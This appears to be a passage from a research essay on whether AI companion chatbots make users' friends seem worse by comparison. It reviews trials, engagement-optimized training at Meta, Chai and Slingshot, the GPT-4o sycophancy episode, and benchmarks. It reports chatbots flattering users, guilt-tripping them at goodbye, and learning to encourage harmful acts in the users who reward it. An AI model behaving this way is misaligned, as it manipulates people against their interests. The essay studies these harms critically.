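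The length of use also matters. The benefits, such as a better mood after one chat, appear at once, while any harm, such as losing touch with a friend, probably takes longer. The small trials that found no difference are also compatible with the French trial. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations or less, a trial with 183 people will usually miss it, while one with 12,365 will usually detect it.

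Surveys can overstate the harm because lonely people seek out AI companions, and trials can understate it because an assigned chatbot is a poor substitute for one people choose. But being required to talk to a chatbot might also do harm. The French participants could pick the tool, but they had to talk to it every day whether or not they felt like it. Someone who opens an app only when miserable might benefit more.

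UBC Psychology reports that Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's trial, thinks companions might help isolated people, such as the elderly, more than students, who have many chances to meet others. There is a little evidence for this. According to Osmonbekov, nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot in a New York pilot program, which reported a fall in loneliness. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone received an Amazon Echo voice assistant, and their loneliness fell slightly over three months.

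The drop was larger for people whose Echo had a screen for video calls. One man used his to call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time. So at least some of the benefit may have come from talking to relatives rather than to Alexa. In that case, the device would have increased people's contact with others instead of displacing it.

### Less company, or less enjoyable company

A chatbot could make people lonelier by displacing time with others or by making others seem worse by comparison, and most of these studies used measures of loneliness that would detect either effect. Displacement is clearest in Zhao and colleagues' trial, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. A woman who asks it for a recipe instead of calling her mother loses a conversation, even if she thinks as highly of her mother as before. Satisfaction with social interactions did rise slightly more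 in the group that went without AI for two weeks, by 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.053). People may have seemed better company without a chatbot to compare them with, but the participants were also seeing more people and may have been having better conversations.

The extra dinners alone in the French trial are harder to explain. Lost time is a poor explanation, because participants only had to hold one brief conversation a day, and ten minutes with a chatbot still leaves time for dinner with a friend. The conversation might have satisfied some of their wish for company, which would still be displacement. It might also have left them brooding, or made dinner with a friend seem like too much effort compared with a chat on the sofa. The researchers planned to measure satisfaction with partners, family and friends, and they report harm across all categories of outcome. But even a clear fall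 in that satisfaction could come from seeing friends less, thinking less highly of them, or being in a bad mood that makes everything seem worse.

In Zhang and colleagues' data on Character.AI users, less time with people accounts for the smaller part of the link between heavier use and lower well-being, though they argue that it is the main explanation. For each standard deviation increase in intensity of use, the path through time with people accounts for a change in well-being of about −0.02 standard deviations. The remaining direct link is −0.06, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). Some of that direct link could arise because ordinary life feels worse by comparison with the chatbot, or because unhappy people use chatbots more.

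Folk and Dunn's results could also come from either cause. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night might feel emotionally isolated because he has stopped calling his friends. Or he might still call them but feel that the chatbot understands him better. Talayeh Aledavood, who worked on the Reddit study, favors an explanation that combines the two. She told Aalto University that constant support from an AI "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", and that over time people stop reaching out. In her account, comparison comes first and displacement follows. The Reddit study can't test this order, because the researchers measured signs of distress in the posts, not how much effort friends seemed to require.

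The best evidence for comparison without displacement is still the finding that the flattering chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives but didn't reduce the time they spent with others. The distinction affects what would help a lonely person. Persuading a man to go out to dinner would solve much of the problem if the chatbot has replaced his evenings out, but he could go every night and still feel alone if the problem is that his friends now seem slow to understand him.

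## How training for approval and engagement produces these effects

If a company trains its chatbot on signs that people like a reply, and people like to feel understood at once, the chatbot will get better at making them feel that way. A user's friends stay the same, so they can seem slow to understand him by comparison, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

Companies have commercial reasons to use such signs. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp point out in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) that companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, all of which bring in more when users stay. Every reply also uses computing power, which the company pays for, so a subscriber who chats for ten minutes a day and never cancels is probably worth more than one who chats all night.

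### From a rating to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that can predict text and fine-tunes it on examples of good replies. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

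People can't rate every reply, so companies train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain how Meta does this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see two replies to the same conversation and pick the more engaging one. The reward model gives the replies scores, a and b, and the difference between the scores predicts the choice:

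P(annotators prefer the first reply) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. A one-point lead makes it 73%, and a two-point lead makes it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices as well as possible.

Suppose a user complains that his brother never calls. One reply tells him that he deserves better, and the other asks when he last called his brother. If annotators pick the first reply 73% of the time, its score ends up about a point higher. A model that matched the annotators' preferences would give the sympathetic reply 73% of the time. But reinforcement learning pushes the model toward the reply with the higher score, so it moves toward giving the sympathetic one every time. Developers usually limit how far the model can drift from its starting point, but the chatbot can still end up favoring such replies much more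 strongly than the annotators did.

### Chatbots trained to bring people back

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an early example. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small reward model on millions of replies from the app. In the most successful version, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking and didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. For each user message, the unchanged chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

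After 30 days, this version had kept 30% more of its new users than the same chatbot without a reward model (for example, 13 in 100 instead of 10). A reward model that predicted only whether the user would keep talking made conversations 24% longer and raised retention by 12%. One that predicted only whether the user would ask for another reply made conversations 4% longer but raised retention by 25%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from giving users fewer bad replies, which a primitive chatbot of that period often produced.

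Meta's characters are a larger and more recent case. Nie and colleagues write that their models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The main reward came from annotators' choices. The team also used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes to select replies for further training. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users did with them.

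The characters also became better in ordinary ways. They followed their descriptions more closely, and on user traffic the share of replies that refused a harmless request fell from over 20% to under 5%. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and a tired friend can't match that cheerfulness. Nie and colleagues don't separate the effects of these changes, so it's unclear how much of the extra engagement came from a better product and how much from the cheerful tone.

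Slingshot AI applies a similar method to Ash, its mental-health chatbot, without retraining the model. In *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), a group of AI agents reads past conversations and rewrites the chatbot's instructions. The company tests the new instructions against the old ones for about two days, and generally keeps whichever bring more people back the next day. After eight rounds, next-day return had risen by an estimated 13%. (The raw results suggest 29%, but picking the winner of each round also picks out lucky results, and the researchers corrected for this.)

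Zhu and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that Ash can't help people who leave, and that users who engage with it more tend to show greater improvement in symptoms of depression. Clinicians review every new version, and the company rejects any that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. These precautions are sensible, but the link between engagement and improvement is weak support for the measure, because people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep up a daily habit.

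### Why the reward misses what happens later

Meta's reward model scores a single reply, given the conversation so far. During reinforcement learning, the team keeps the earlier conversation fixed and improves only the last reply. Two replies with the same score have the same influence on training, even if one leads the user to call his brother and the other leads to a quarrel at Christmas, because the model computes the score before either event happens.

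A company could ask users about their lives, but the answers would come slowly and be hard to use. Ibrahim and colleagues needed three weeks and hundreds of people to detect a small fall in satisfaction with others. A company that ran such a trial for each version of its chatbot would get one result per version and would not learn which of the hundred or more replies each person received had caused the harm. A thumbs-up arrives almost at once and applies to one reply. Zhu and colleagues write that the outcomes they care about "mature too slowly to optimize against".

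Return visits are also a weak measure because harm can increase them. A man may come back to a chatbot because it helps him, or because his friends now seem dull by comparison. In the second case, his alternatives have become worse, in Thibaut and Kelley's terms. A company that selects for retention would count both visits as successes, so it might unknowingly favor chatbots that make ordinary life seem worse. No company has published data that could show whether this happens.

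### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained that it trains its models with several weighted reward signals, for example for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

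Giving user approval more weight in training can make a model favor flattery, even if what each signal measures stays the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply's total is 0.9 − 0.4w and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3w. Training therefore favors the honest reply when w is below about 0.43 and the flattering reply when w is above that.

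Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, the users who tried it seemed to like it, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, this version won the trials because users returned more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

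The episode is good evidence that popularity in a short trial can hide a serious fault. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to hold back a model over problems with its behavior, even if users like the model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone that October. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth and flattery rose together, though a warmer tone doesn't have to bring more flattery.

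### Learning which users to flatter

Unlike the GPT-4o episode, an experiment can isolate the effect of user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. The model gave safe advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the harmful behavior.

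In another version, only 2% of the users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and to give nearly everyone else proper advice, because this raises the average rating. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1, and that 2% of users approve only of encouragement while 98% approve only of warnings. Warning everyone averages 0.96, and encouraging everyone averages −0.96. Encouraging the 2% and warning the rest averages 1, the highest possible score. That is only 0.04 more than warning everyone, but training still produced the targeted behavior.

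Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the trained models, so a company that relied on them could miss the problem. The experiment's main weakness is its simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward harmful replies. They described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, though the model still learned to target them without that description. The experiment shows what training will do if some real users reward harmful replies, but not how many do. A companion might similarly learn which users enjoy hearing that their friends don't deserve them, though Williams and colleagues didn't test that.

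### Replies that discourage goodbye

Companions can also pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues had an AI model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply emotionally pressured the user to stay. It did in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, did so in none of its conversations.

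To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants got either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on those from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Inclination to quit the app (out of 100) |
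|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |

The increases look enormous because almost nobody keeps talking after a neutral farewell. The hint kept people for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained part of the extra messages after all five replies, but people didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the user repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one who reassured the pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

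A minute or so matters little unless it happens every night. The pleading may do more to make friendships feel worse by comparison, because friends usually let people go home. Someone used to a companion that begs them to stay might mistake a friend's easy goodbye for indifference, although these experiments didn't measure that.

The audit can't show where the replies come from. A company may have written instructions for them, or training for engagement may have favored them. Users also created many of the characters on these platforms, and some users like possessive lovers. Chai had published an account of its training for retention two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used such replies, so retention training alone poorly explains the differences between them.

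### Jealousy, memory and constant availability

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests possible causes of traits such as jealousy and a constant need for reassurance. One is training for engagement, which the developers of XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users, did openly. Another is the text that models learn from, which includes a lot of fiction about jealous lovers. A third is the wish to make a character believable. The paper presents these as hypotheses for others to test.

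Jealousy and neediness in a companion could do different kinds of harm. A companion that expresses jealousy might say that a friend neglects the user, which could lower the user's opinion of that friend. One that seems needy is more likely to keep the user at home out of duty, without necessarily making friends seem worse. One Replika user stopped talking to their companion for a day after realizing that its existence seemed to depend on them, and worried about what would become of it if they could never return.

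The effects of memory are less clear. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it generally does, and it made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Technology executive Mikhail Parakhin, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves*, says that turning memory off does not fix a model that training has already made sycophantic.

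A chatbot's constant availability doesn't depend on its training. It answers within seconds at any hour, and companies have a reason to keep it fast. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A friend may take all afternoon to reply, so even a chatbot with an ideal training objective would make her seem slow. A notification from it during dinner would invite the comparison while she was telling a story.

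### What outsiders have to infer

Most companies don't publish their training objectives. Chai, Meta and Slingshot have described theirs in papers, but may have changed them since. Most chat logs are also private, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying court documents and simulated conversations, Lindahl reports. Court documents can show how a relationship with a chatbot developed, but they over-represent the cases that ended worst.

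In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the complaints also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to increase engagement and build dependency. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

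The evidence connecting a company's business motives to users' opinions of their friends has to be pieced together from separate studies. Chai and Meta showed that selecting for engagement increases it. Williams and colleagues showed that training on approval can produce harmful agreement, at least with simulated users, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that agreement lowered people's satisfaction with others. None of these researchers trained one companion to retain users and another for a different goal, then asked both groups of users about their friends.

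### Would users leave a product that harmed them?

Defenders of these products can reply that people choose them freely. Many users want a devoted companion, some write the jealous characters themselves, and most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. Users can also leave, and De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of them in the long run. Defenders can argue that if a product made people miserable, the company would soon see it in its retention figures.

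This works for harms that users notice and blame on the product. People who imagined a companion grabbing their arm were much more inclined to quit. But people stayed longest when the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, and they were no more inclined to quit than after a neutral farewell. They were judging a single message in an imaginary app, and might tire of such hints after a month. Still, a company that chose whichever messages kept users talking without driving them away would keep the hint and drop the arm-grabbing.

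Comparison harm is especially hard for users to trace to the product. A man who has started to find his friends tedious will probably blame them rather than the chatbot. His boredom with them then gives him no reason to leave the chatbot and some reason to use it more.

A person may also choose something without wanting to be someone who chooses it. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to a smoker who wants one now but also wants to quit. A companion that keeps a user talking at midnight may be giving him what he wants at that moment, even though he had planned to be asleep by eleven so he could meet his sister for breakfast. Retention figures record that he stayed, without accounting for those plans.

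Even users who leave may do so too late to avoid the harm. The young man who had given up Grok was still comparing people with it.

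## How the harm could be measured

If a man grows bored with his friends after he starts using an AI companion, the companion may be the cause, or he and his friends may have drifted apart. To find out, researchers have to ask him about his friends before he starts and again some weeks later, and do the same with similar people who don't use a companion.

### A formula for comparison harm

The measure compares two changes:

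D = (U₂ − U₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Researchers could ask users to rate ordinary activities and people before and after a period of use, and ask a control group to do the same at the same two times. If the users' average rating falls more, or rises less, than the control group's, that is evidence of comparison harm.

In an invented example, users' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fall from 70 to 66, and the control group's fall from 70 to 69, perhaps because the second survey took place in a gloomy November. D is (66 − 70) − (69 − 70) = −3. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the effect size d is 3 / 15 = 0.2.

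Subtracting the control group's change removes effects that both groups share, such as the effect of November. It can't remove the effect of a private crisis, which was also a limitation of the study of Replika users on Reddit, so researchers have to assign people to groups at random.

Participants should rate the same people and activities both times. Suppose a man rates three friends at 80, 60 and 40, an average of 60. A companion then makes each of them seem 5 points worse, and he stops seeing the third. If he rates only the friends he still sees, the average rises to 65, even though every friend seems worse to him than before. The French trial has a similar weakness, because Fréget and colleagues plan to measure satisfaction with a partner only among people who have one at the time of the survey. If talking to an AI led some unhappy couples to separate, their low scores would drop out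 of the final average.

### Worse friends or a stricter scale

Suppose a man rates his friend's company 8 out of 10 before using an AI companion and 6 afterwards. He may enjoy her company less, or he may enjoy it as much as ever but rate it lower because a 10 now means being understood within seconds.

Health researchers call the second possibility response shift, a change in what a person's answer means. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* divides it into three kinds. In recalibration, the person's standard for a rating of 8 changes. In reprioritization, what matters to the person changes, so that a man who used to value a friend's jokes now cares more about how fast she replies. In reconceptualization, the person's definition changes, so that "a good friend" comes to mean someone who agrees with him.

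The term "response shift" dates from 1979. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes how George Howard and his colleagues studied a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterward, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, but they said in interviews that the course had helped. Howard suspected that they had learned to recognize dogmatism, and he proposed a "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves again after the course. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* describes a patient who rates his pain at 8 before radiation therapy and 5 after it, then decides that the 8 should have been a 6. By his new standard, the pain fell by 1 point instead of 3.

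Response shift isn't limited to patients. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2021) found signs in British survey data that unemployment and widowhood particularly affect how people use a satisfaction scale. *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) reported long interviews with 100 people about how they turn a judgment of their lives into a number, and questioned the usual assumption that the same number means the same thing over time. A control group can remove shifts that happen to everybody, such as those that come from answering the same survey twice, but not a shift that the companion causes.

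Researchers usually treat response shift as a nuisance to remove, but here it may be part of the harm, because the theory of comparison levels predicts that people's standards for friends will rise. *Response shifting*, a review of interview studies with patients, likewise found that recalibration was related to comparisons with other people and with the patient's own past. The harm depends on the effects of the stricter standard. If the man rates his friend a 6 but enjoys her company as much as before and sees her as often, he has lost little. He has lost much more if he sits through dinner wishing he were at home with the chatbot. Researchers need other evidence to distinguish these cases, since he rates her a 6 in both.

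### Mood, anchors and choices

The then-test is a poor choice for this purpose because it depends on memory. In Novemsky and Ratner's experiments with jellybeans, some people later recalled a contrast they had never felt.

Experience sampling avoids most of this problem. An app prompts people at random moments to record what they are doing, who is with them and how they feel. Five prompts a day for two weeks add up to 70. If a participant is with friends or family for a fifth of them and answers three quarters of those, researchers get about ten ratings of his mood in company. The method also distinguishes displacement, which reduces the number of prompts that arrive while he is with other people, from comparison harm, which makes him feel worse at those times.

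Kirk and colleagues asked people about their mood just before and after each conversation with the chatbot, and a trial of comparison harm could use the same questions at dinner. But a prompt would interrupt the dinner and give the man time to compare, which increased contrast in the potato-chip experiments. He may also ignore his phone when he is enjoying himself most. Both problems should affect the control group too, so they matter less for D than for the ratings themselves.

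Another remedy is to keep the meaning of the scale constant. *Measuring Scale Norming in Longitudinal Life Satisfaction Reporting* (Fabian, 2021) proposed asking people to describe what each point means to them, then showing them their descriptions in later surveys. For example, someone rating his friends might write that an 8 is a friend he looks forward to seeing and feels better after seeing. If a friend still fits that description but he now wants to give her a 6, his scale has changed.

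To check whether people's standards have changed, survey researchers ask them to rate the same short descriptions of invented people twice. A lower second rating usually means that someone is using the scale more strictly. This check fails here, because a companion that makes real friends seem dull should make an invented friend seem dull too. A description of something unrelated, such as a hotel room, works better. If someone also rates the hotel room lower the second time, they are probably marking everything down.

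Researchers could also measure the harm through people's choices, which don't depend on a rating scale. Fréget and colleagues planned to ask how many euros people would want for giving up AI for a week, which measures how much they value the AI. To measure comparison harm, researchers could offer people real money to cancel a dinner with a friend and find the lowest amount they would accept. A lower price could mean that the evening at home has improved because it now includes the companion, rather than that the friend has become worse company. To avoid this problem, researchers could have people choose between two hours with the friend and two hours alone with a magazine, both without a phone.

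The table shows what each measure should find for the man whose rating of his friend fell from 8 to 6.

| Measure | If he enjoys her company less | If he only uses the scale more strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating of the friend | Falls | Falls |
| Mood during dinner with her | Falls | Little change |
| Rating of a described hotel room | Little change | Falls, if he is stricter about everything |
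| Money he wants for canceling a dinner | Falls | Little change |

Researchers should also keep collecting ratings after people stop using the companion. If ratings recover within days, participants may just have been tired or missing the chatbot. If they recover over several months, the memory of the companion is probably fading. The young man who kept comparing people with Grok after he left it might show no recovery. Such follow-ups are practical. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Guingrich and Graziano contacted their participants again four weeks after the trial. It also reports that the word games proved more habit-forming than Replika.

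### What existing questionnaires miss

Most trials use questionnaires that psychologists wrote for other purposes. Each could miss a decline in how good ordinary life seems, or even show an improvement.

| What it measures | Typical question | How it could miss comparison harm |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | How often do you lack companionship? | A user may count the chatbot as companionship |
| Social contact | How many friends do you see or hear from? | He may see them as often and enjoy it less |
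| Life satisfaction | Are you satisfied with your life? | A nightly peak can raise the total while everything else seems worse |
| Dependence on a chatbot | Do you want to bring it your problems? | He may rely on it and still think highly of his friends |
| Dissociation | Do your surroundings feel unreal? | A kitchen can seem unreal without seeming worse |

The French trial measured loneliness with a three-question version of the UCLA scale. People answer "hardly ever", "some of the time" or "often", and the total runs from 3 to 9, so someone who now enjoys his friends' company slightly less may not change any of his answers. Kirk and colleagues merged loneliness and social contact into one score for social health, so if a chatbot relieved loneliness but reduced contact, the two changes could cancel out. The Post-Game Depression Scale comes closer to measuring the harm, but only in its questions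 about whether other media have become less enjoyable.

Changing the questions partway through a study makes measurement even harder. In their first survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues asked people to pick one main reason for using it. They found that many people had several reasons, so a year later they asked people to rate each reason separately. The second question is better, but researchers can't directly compare the two answers to see whether a person was using the chatbot more for company.

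### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding an effect that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For d = 0.2, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or about 390 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so d = 0.1 requires about 1,570 per group. If a fifth of participants drop out, researchers would need to start with about 490 per group to end with 390.

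Using the first-survey ratings can reduce these numbers, depending on how strongly they correlate with the later ones. If the correlation is r, a regression that predicts the second rating from the first multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With r = 0.6, about 250 people per group are enough. Subtracting the first rating, as in the formula for D, multiplies the number by 2(1 − r), which gives about 310. When r is below 0.5, subtraction requires more people than ignoring the first survey. Fréget and colleagues sensibly used the regression for their main analysis, since in a randomized trial it estimates the same effect as D more precisely.

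### Finding a badly affected minority

An average drop of 3 points could come from one user in ten losing 30 points. Ratings in the companion group would then be more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 17.5 instead of 15, so researchers should report the spread as well as the average.

Researchers have to compare the share of users whose ratings plunged with the share in the control group, because some people's ratings will fall for other reasons, such as a quarrel with a friend. Suppose that 12% of users and 5% of controls drop by at least 20 points. The companion then accounts for 7 extra cases per 100 users, or about one in every 14. Epidemiologists call this second figure, 14, the number needed to harm, and Kirk and colleagues calculated the same kind of figure for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. A trial needs about 245 people per group to detect a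 difference between 12% and 5%, but about 8,200 per group to detect one between 6% and 5%.

Finding out who is at risk is harder. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether particular kinds of people, such as the lonely or the religious, responded more strongly to companion-like conditions. None of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This is weak evidence that everybody responds alike, because detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

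The people worst affected may also leave before the final survey. Fréget and colleagues planned to check for this by trimming. If 90% of controls and 80% of users finish, researchers calculate the result twice, once without the highest ninth of the controls' scores and once without the lowest ninth. The range between the two results applies only to people who would have finished whichever group they were in. Researchers would have to contact people who quit because the companion upset them to learn how they were affected.

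### Testing chatbots without users

Companies release models faster than anyone can run month-long trials, so researchers also test chatbots directly, with written prompts or simulated users. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 prompts based on 31 behaviors that Reddit users described, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. A language model then graded one reply per prompt from each of four mid-2025 models. All four encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable, though results varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4 setting few boundaries for vulnerable users and OpenAI's o3-mini setting more. Of the labels for encouraging companionship, the least common was the one closest to comparison harm, for replies that present the AI as better than people.

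Newer models do better on a similar test. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. It checked the replies for violations of a design code, such as flattery, claims to have feelings and offers to replace human company. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. Grok-3, which is 19 months older than Grok-4.7, failed 67.3%. Across all the models, replies failed 63% of the checks for offers to replace human company.

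These rates don't describe ordinary use, since Huang and colleagues selected messages that had led some older model to fail. The code also lets an informed adult override its rules, for instance by asking for role-play. A low score for Grok is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a user who, like the 19-year-old, announces that they are going to have an intimate conversation.

A good score can also depend on the chatbot's instructions. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that most models in HumaneBench, a test by Building Humane Technology, behaved well by default but were easy to steer. ForkLog reports that 10 of the 15 models began acting harmfully after a simple instruction to disregard people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept putting users first under pressure. A companion app writes its characters'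 instructions, so although it wouldn't use one this blunt, a test of the underlying model may not predict how the app behaves.

Simulated users allow longer tests. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports on 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, in which the simulated users tried to draw out bad behavior. In emotional conversations, the models avoided inviting the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. This low score doesn't necessarily indicate harm, because a friend who asks "What happened next?" would also fail the test.

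Longer tests matter because a chatbot's reply depends on what came before. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave models matched messages after different simulated histories, only some of which were full of intimate confessions. The histories changed the replies, particularly whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view. The effect grew with the total amount of intimate disclosure and lasted several turns after the user went back to small talk. A test that starts without any conversation history could therefore miss how a companion talks to someone who has confided in it for a year.

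### Laboratories' own tests

OpenAI has tested its models for emotional reliance since October 2025. The test, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, checks whether replies break the company's rules against encouraging unhealthy attachment. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model's August update, simulated users try to provoke such replies over a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in 3.9% of its messages, compared with 1.1% for the model it replaced. OpenAI calls the two results largely comparable, and the difference may be due to chance.

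The report also shows why such scores need checking against real use. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but when OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in bad replies on self-harm or emotional reliance. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy. A month later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance with users under 18. Anthropic said in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on evaluations that included user well-being.

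No one has yet shown that any of these tests predicts what happens to people. Huang and colleagues describe a violation as a sign of risk rather than proof of harm, and MIT Media Lab calls linking scores to people's lives an essential next step. In one of the two large trials of chatbot behavior, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot left its users less satisfied with other people. In the other, Kirk and colleagues' warmer chatbots also scored much higher for sycophancy but had no detectable effect on loneliness or emotional health. A large change in a test score can therefore leave some outcomes unchanged, though Kirk and colleagues didn't ask about satisfaction with friends.

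To check a benchmark properly, researchers could randomly assign people to a dozen chatbots with widely different scores, measure D for each chatbot against a common control group, and see whether the worst scorers do the most harm. Adding people would make each estimate of D more precise, but with only twelve chatbots, only a strong relation between benchmark score and D would show up clearly.

### Data that only the companies have

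Companies can already search their records for signs of attachment. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.5 million people among a billion users. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found rare cases where Claude undermined users' ability to make their own decisions. Those users at first rated the conversations positively, which is another reason not to rely on thumbs-up ratings.

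Outsiders can't check such estimates without knowing how the company defined attachment and how often its software misses it or wrongly flags it. Errors matter more when attachment is so rare. If 0.15% of users are attached and the software wrongly flags 0.15% of the rest, about half of the people it flags aren't attached. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that conversations showing signs of psychosis or mania are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

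Chat logs also don't record how much a user enjoyed dinner with his sister. For that, researchers need survey answers linked to the company's records:

- **Use:** when each person talked to the chatbot and for how long, including people who later quit.
- **Versions:** which model and instructions each person had, and when they changed.
- **Experiments:** which version the company randomly assigned to each person in its own product tests.
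- **Conversations:** counts of relevant events, such as the chatbot criticizing a friend, or full chats from users who agree to share them.

Game researchers already work this way with publishers. Intimate conversations need more protection than records of how long people played Animal Crossing. A company could give researchers the survey answers and the version each person had, without names or chats, and that would be enough to calculate D. Guingrich and Graziano asked for permission to read participants' chats only at the end of their trial, because people who expect someone to read their conversations may talk differently.

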